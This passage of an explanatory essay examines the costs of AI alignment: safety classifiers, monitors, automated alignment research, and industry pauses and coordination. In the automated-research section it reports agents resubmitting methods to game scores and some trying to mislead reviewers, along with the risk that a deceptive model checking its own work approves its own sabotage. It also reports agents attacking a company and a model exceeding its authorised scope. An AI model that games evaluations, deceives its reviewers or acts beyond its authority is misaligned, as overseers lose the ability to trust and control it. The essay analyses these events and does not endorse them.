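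However, the larger classifier accounts for nearly all of the remaining extra compute. Its share falls only if it can stay small while the model grows, or if the probe sends it fewer cases. But a small classifier would be weaker than the model it checks, and the theorem of Ball and colleagues shows that such filters can't guarantee safety for every model. A filter might therefore use a smaller share of the total compute only by becoming less secure.

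The classifiers don't meet the security requirement today either. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on the newest system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. That is a good result for a product, but it doesn't rule out a better attack. The classifiers also mainly protect against people misusing a model, which is a different problem from a model turning against its operators.

Monitoring a model for its own misbehaviour seems to cost more. OpenAI added this monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but gave no figure. So more capable models can create costs that their predecessors didn't have.

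### Automating the research

Human researchers have done most of the work of making safeguards better and cheaper. If AI systems could do it instead, research costs might fall sharply. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The tests covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

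For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, tried them in runs of about half an hour, and shared the results. The agents never saw the test questions, and any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability was disqualified. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about.

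Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers worked on seven of the same failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from around 150 scored attempts while the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which agents supply many promising methods and people refine them.

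An agent costs about $4 an hour, while each researcher received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, excluding graphics processors, and one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200. The agents' advantage is that they can make many attempts for the same money.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show Sonnet did most of the work of aligning Opus.

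AI is automating capability research too, so making alignment research cheaper doesn't automatically make its cost sublinear. As a made-up example, suppose a developer spends 90 units on capability research and 10 on alignment.

| Effect of automation | Capability research | Alignment research | Alignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Both become ten times cheaper | 9 | 1 | 10% |
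| Capability ten times cheaper, alignment three times | 9 | 3.3 | 27% |
| Capability ten times cheaper, alignment thirty times | 9 | 0.33 | 4% |

Alignment's share falls only if automation helps alignment more than capability. Chen and colleagues worry that it could help capability more. Their agents could test an idea in half an hour, but some failures may appear only when an AI works for days, and capability work usually gets faster feedback.

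Automation also requires people to trust the automated work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. Having a person spend an hour checking each attempt, at $150 an hour, would have cost about $240,000, so they used Opus 4.8 to check the work of Opus 4.8. Their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, as they acknowledge, but a deceptive model in both roles could approve its own sabotage.

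Automated alignment research could fail even if the agents doing it are honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next system when they hadn't. This is worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can still stop.

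Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing tasks that benchmarks can judge. They name eliciting a model's latent knowledge as one of the tasks that benchmarks can't judge. Automation can therefore reduce the cost of fixing known, measurable failures. For other failures, developers again have to choose between relying on work that nobody can check and falling behind competitors who rely on it.

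### Will developers accept a delay?

According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it reduces capability only slightly and is easy to add to existing training. Christiano makes a stronger claim about burdensome methods, that nobody can safely adopt them alone. Decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 partly tested this claim.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out what safeguards it needs as its models improve. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Christiano's claim well, since a company that had promised to pause on its own made pausing depend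 on how close its rivals were.

The events of the summer seem to point the other way. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

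These pauses show that developers will accept some delay without an agreement, but a short pause sets a developer back much less than a lasting slowdown. Suppose the length of the tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months. A two-week pause leaves a developer about 8% behind its rivals in task length, and the gap doesn't grow. A method that slows progress by a tenth leaves it 34% behind after two years and 56% behind after four.

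The two companies also slowed down at about the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. Both had commercial reasons to be careful, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority. When alignment makes a product better, revenue from the product covers some of the cost of alignment. The shelved release is the strongest evidence against Christiano's claim, because OpenAI gave up a planned product with no guarantee that its rivals would wait. Still, none of these decisions shows that a developer would accept a permanent disadvantage to make its systems safe.

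### Coordination instead of competitiveness

Some people would respond by changing the rules of competition instead of looking for methods that handicap developers less. A handicap hurts a developer only if its rivals don't share it, so a method with a fairly large handicap could be good enough if everyone had to use it. Christiano accepts this in principle but thinks that agreement becomes harder to reach as the handicap grows.

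Suppose a developer that secretly breaks an agreement to use a safety method saves the method's whole cost, but pays a penalty of half its revenue if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected penalty is 15% of revenue, so a developer that cares only about money will comply if the method costs less than that. If better inspection raises the chance of detection to 80%, the developer will comply if the method costs less than 40% of revenue. A method that costs 1% of revenue needs little enforcement, because any chance of detection above 2% is enough.

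In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

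Neither company committed to slowing down alone. Christiano would predict this, because accepting evaluators burdens a company far less than slowing down does. But evaluators could also make violations easier to detect, which could make a more demanding agreement possible later.

An agreement also has to specify exactly what developers must do. In response to the news about Astra, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning, which he said would take "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. Inspectors could check fairly easily whether developers comply with a limit on loops, but it would be much harder to check that a model's written reasoning reveals what it intends to do.

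Coordination can make an uncompetitive alignment method practical to use, but somebody still has to find a method that works. If nobody has one, an agreement can only require developers to wait, and the losses from waiting grow for as long as the search continues.
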